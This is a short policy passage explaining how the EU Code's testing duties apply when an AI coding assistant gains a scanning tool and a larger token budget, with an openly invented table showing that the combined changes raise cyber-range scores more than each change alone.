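The EU Code sets the strictest rule here, but what it requires depends on what the developer tested in January. If the developer had tested the model with a similar scanning tool and 100 million tokens, its safety case would already cover the new product. If it had tested only the product it was about to sell, it would have good reason to expect a different result, since models did better on AISI's cyber ranges after the same tenfold increase in tokens.

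The answer also depends on who makes the change. If the vendor of the coding assistant adds the tool and raises the budget, it does no training, so the Commission's compute threshold doesn't make it a provider, and it might have no duty to test. The model's developer would have to update its report if it had reasonable grounds to think that this new use undermined its safety case, but it might not know about the change.

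Suppose the developer does test before releasing the changes, and measures each one separately as well as both together. These results are invented.

| Configuration | Score | Score plus error margin |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 40% | 48% |
| New tool only | 43% | 51% |
| Larger budget only | 46% | 54% |
| Both changes | 55% | 63% |

Separately, the scanner adds 3 points and the larger token budget adds 6. The sum of these gains would bring the upper figure to 57%, still below 60%. But the scanner finds more targets than the model could work through on its old budget, so the two changes together add 15 points and the claim is no longer supported. If each change were tested only separately, both would be allowed. The developer therefore has to test the combination it plans to sell. With these results, it could release the scanner in April with the old token budget, but it would have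 to strengthen its safeguards before releasing both changes together.
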